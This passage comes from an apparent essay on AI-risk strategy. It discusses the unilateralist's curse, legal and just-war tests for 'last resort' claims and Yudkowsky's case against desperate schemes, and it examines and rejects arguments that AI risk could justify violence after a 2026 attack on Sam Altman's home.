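The curse can also stop good actions. If a treaty needs ten countries to ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. So there are likely to be too many attempts at actions that one company can take alone, and too few agreements that need everyone's consent. This partly explains why halts look infeasible and pivotal acts look tempting, regardless of which is better.

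#### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act or block an action alone should do so less often, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

The agents could share their information and reasoning. This takes time, and they may not know of one another. Sharing can also be dangerous, for example if they disagree about whether to publish the recipe for a virus. Even fully informed people may still disagree.

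An agent could instead take into account that her judgement will matter only if everyone else has judged differently. Suppose three developers are each right 90% of the time, and a plan is equally likely to be good or harmful. A developer who judges it good should be 90% confident. If she learns that the other two independently judged it harmful, her confidence should fall to 10%. Even without asking them, she can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where the agents' errors are as large as the typical differences between projects, the required benefit roughly doubles when the number of agents rises from two to four. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, and it requires knowing how reliable the others are.

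The third way is to leave the decision to someone else while keeping one's own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, though that person could still make mistakes. Deferring to laws and established institutions is more sensible, but they may be slow, corrupt or wrong, and some decisions about AI may have no institution to make them. The rule also restrains only people who accept it, so those who don't could still act on their own judgment.

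*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, noting that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. People who defied general opinion have sometimes done a lot of good. This is a strong argument for tolerating unpopular books and experiments, since others can drop a bad idea later. It is a much weaker argument for a pivotal act, because Bostrom and his colleagues find that the curse is most severe when nobody can reverse the action.

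### Tests that ethics and law already apply

People claimed that nothing else would work long before anyone worried about AI, and philosophers and judges have developed tests for the claim.

| Test | What the actor has to show | Must every alternative have been tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort, in just war theory | Other ways of stopping the aggression are impractical or would not work | No, though an actor who has tried nothing will seldom have enough evidence |
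| Supreme emergency, proposed by the philosopher Michael Walzer | The danger is imminent and of an extreme kind, and no other response has a reasonable chance | No |
| Least restrictive means, in US rights law | No less restrictive measure would achieve the government's purpose as well | No, but the government has to answer the plausible alternatives |

Walzer warns against reading "last resort" literally, because a government can always send another diplomatic note or hold another meeting, so no war would ever qualify. Meeting the last-resort condition is also never enough by itself. The Catholic Church's catechism, for instance, also requires serious prospects of success and forbids a war that would cause worse evils than it removed. It leaves the judgement of whether these conditions are met to those responsible for the common good. A country that meets the last-resort condition but fails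 the others may not fight, however bad its remaining options are.

The supreme emergency argument is about deliberately killing civilians, which is worse than going to war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer considers Britain's 1940 decision to bomb German cities, when bombers were almost its only way of striking Germany and a Nazi victory seemed close. He thinks the bombing might have been justified then, even though nobody could be sure it would work, but not if there had been a reasonable chance of some other way. He thinks this justification had expired by 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war. Most of the bombing came afterwards. Anyone who claims that AI has created an emergency should therefore say what would end it, and who would make the people with emergency powers give them up.

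American courts apply the least-restrictive-means test to laws that burden certain basic rights, and the government must prove that the law passes. In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), Arkansas wanted to stop a Muslim prisoner from growing a half-inch beard, partly because he might hide something in it. The Supreme Court asked why guards could not simply search the beard, and why most other American prison systems could allow such beards. Arkansas had no good answer and lost. Supporters of global surveillance would have similar trouble explaining why supervising the companies that make DNA would not be enough.

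In *United States v. Wilgus* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the government has to refute only the alternatives that the challenger proposes, not every conceivable one. This rule resembles Kitcher's policy of asking critics to produce a rival theory, and it has the same weakness when an action is irreversible.

### Desperate schemes

When Yudkowsky announced the "death with dignity" strategy in April 2022, he thought humanity was almost certain to die, and he spent much of the announcement arguing against desperate responses. He defined dignity by humanity's odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds adding the same amount of dignity, however low they started.

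In the announcement, an imagined questioner has a clever scheme that probably won't work. He asks whether he should act as though it will, since everybody will die if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says no, because people who make one convenient assumption seldom stop there. Someone who makes five, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has about one chance in 3,000 of being real. Yudkowsky adds that such schemes usually do active harm, because their inventors have answered every objection with "we're doomed anyway". They also take resources from people who could have made use of unexpected good news, which he considers the most likely way for humanity to survive.

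Someone who sees a 20% chance of survival can calculate that, with so little to lose, a plan is worth trying even if it is more likely to backfire than to work. Yudkowsky distrusts the figures that go into this calculation. He writes that in a field as new as this, a complicated plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none. Taken literally, this would rule out every plan, including an international halt. It makes more sense as a demand to discount untested plans heavily, and to apply the same discount to one's favourite.

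Hardly anyone can tell whether a drastic plan would raise the chance of saving eight billion lives by one in 100,000 or lower it by the same amount. An increase that small would be worth 80,000 lives in expectation, which might seem to justify breaking almost any rule. But if the person acting is as likely to be wrong as right about the direction, the expected benefit is zero, and she has still broken the rule.

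Yudkowsky says much the same of himself. He would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he thinks no such act exists. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. This leaves open what he would do if he thought such an act would succeed.

### Whether AI risk could justify violence

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. The authorities said he had written about AI's danger to humanity and had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the two campaign groups, which faced questions after the attack, condemned it and said he had never been a member. The Decoder's *Man who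 firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server.

Some supporters of faster AI development called the campaigners' condemnation of violence incoherent. If AI is going to kill everyone, they argued, violence against the people building it must be justified, so those who reject violence are either cowards or do not believe what they say. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many examples of this argument. *Taking political violence seriously* describes a sincere version. A friend of its author felt that if superintelligence were possible, he would want to kill everyone working on it, and so he insisted that it must be impossible.

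Both versions assume that violence would work and that anything that works is permissible if the stakes are high enough. Soares answered that high stakes "don't transform bad strategies into good ones".

#### Reasons that rest on consequences

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues mainly that violence would not stop AI, and compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. He says no single researcher, executive or company is essential, because others would take over the work and buy the chips. Violence would only delay the disaster a little, as would the voluntary restraint he dismissed in *AGI Ruin*.

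*Taking political violence seriously* (2026) calls this a poor analogy, since frightening researchers could conceivably slow AI down, whereas killing puppies has nothing to do with cancer. It also considers large, organised campaigns, which Yudkowsky's argument about single attacks does not cover, and argues that they would need far more coordination than a worldwide ban, all of it in secret. Governments can negotiate a ban openly and build up to it through smaller laws. If so, anyone who rejects a ban as unrealistic has even more reason to reject violence.

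Violence would probably also damage the cause. *You can't trust violence* (2026) argues that it would discredit campaigners, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a national security matter, which would make international cooperation harder. According to *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, employees of AI companies would band together and distrust colleagues who raised concerns.

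The evidence for a backlash is weaker than these writers' confidence suggests. Campaigners often cite research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but those movements sought independence or regime change. In the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, one reader cites a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues that pooled experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protests increased support for the cause, while violent ones had a slightly negative effect that could easily have been chance. After reviewing the research, the reader was 80% confident that violent protests do not work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another reader objected that such experiments miss the effects of intimidation. Weak evidence of a backlash still does not support violence, because that would take evidence that violence works.

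#### Reasons that rest on rules

If violence would work, the arguments in the previous four paragraphs would no longer count against it, and judging by consequences could give a different answer from following a rule against violence. *Taking political violence seriously* calls violence immoral but sets this aside, and sees a case for pressing a button that would pause AI indefinitely but kill millions of people. Mowshowitz rejects any such case, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He thinks people stress its ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong.

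Yudkowsky's rule has an exception for the state's enforcement of the law. He argues that lawful force, at its best, comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. A reader objected that states can also be capricious, and that Parliament had the better claim to lawfulness when it fought King Charles I. The objection is sound, but it doesn't help a lone attacker's case, because he gives his victims no rule they could obey to avoid being attacked.

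Yudkowsky's position rests on both. When people asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, he denied having said so and, according to a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, linked to his old essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". The essay argues that human brains are good at finding noble reasons for harmful acts, so people do better by keeping certain rules even when breaking one seems to be for the best. The consequences of these rules justify them, but people aren't supposed to recalculate those consequences in each case.

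The unilateralist's curse supports a firm rule against violence. If 10,000 people are deeply afraid of AI and each has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help, at least one of them almost certainly will. Better arguments about strategy would lower the 0.1%, but a firm rule also protects against the people those arguments fail to convince.

In the ethics of self-defence, "it would not work" is a moral objection as well as a strategic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) reports broad agreement that people may harm an attacker to save a life. It separates justifications based on the attacker's liability, meaning that he has lost his usual protection against harm, from those based on choosing the lesser evil. An AI researcher who sincerely believes that her work makes people safer is very unlike someone trying to commit murder.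 Both justifications also normally require the harm to be necessary to avert the threat, and harm that averts nothing does not meet that requirement.

Governments enforcing a treaty could meet more of these conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, North Korea steals chips and builds a secret data centre. The other powers tell North Korea plainly to shut the site down, and they destroy it with conventional weapons only if diplomacy fails. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. Whether that risk is justified depends on how likely the data centre is to end the world, and on whether the other powers could stop it by cutting off its chips or electricity instead.
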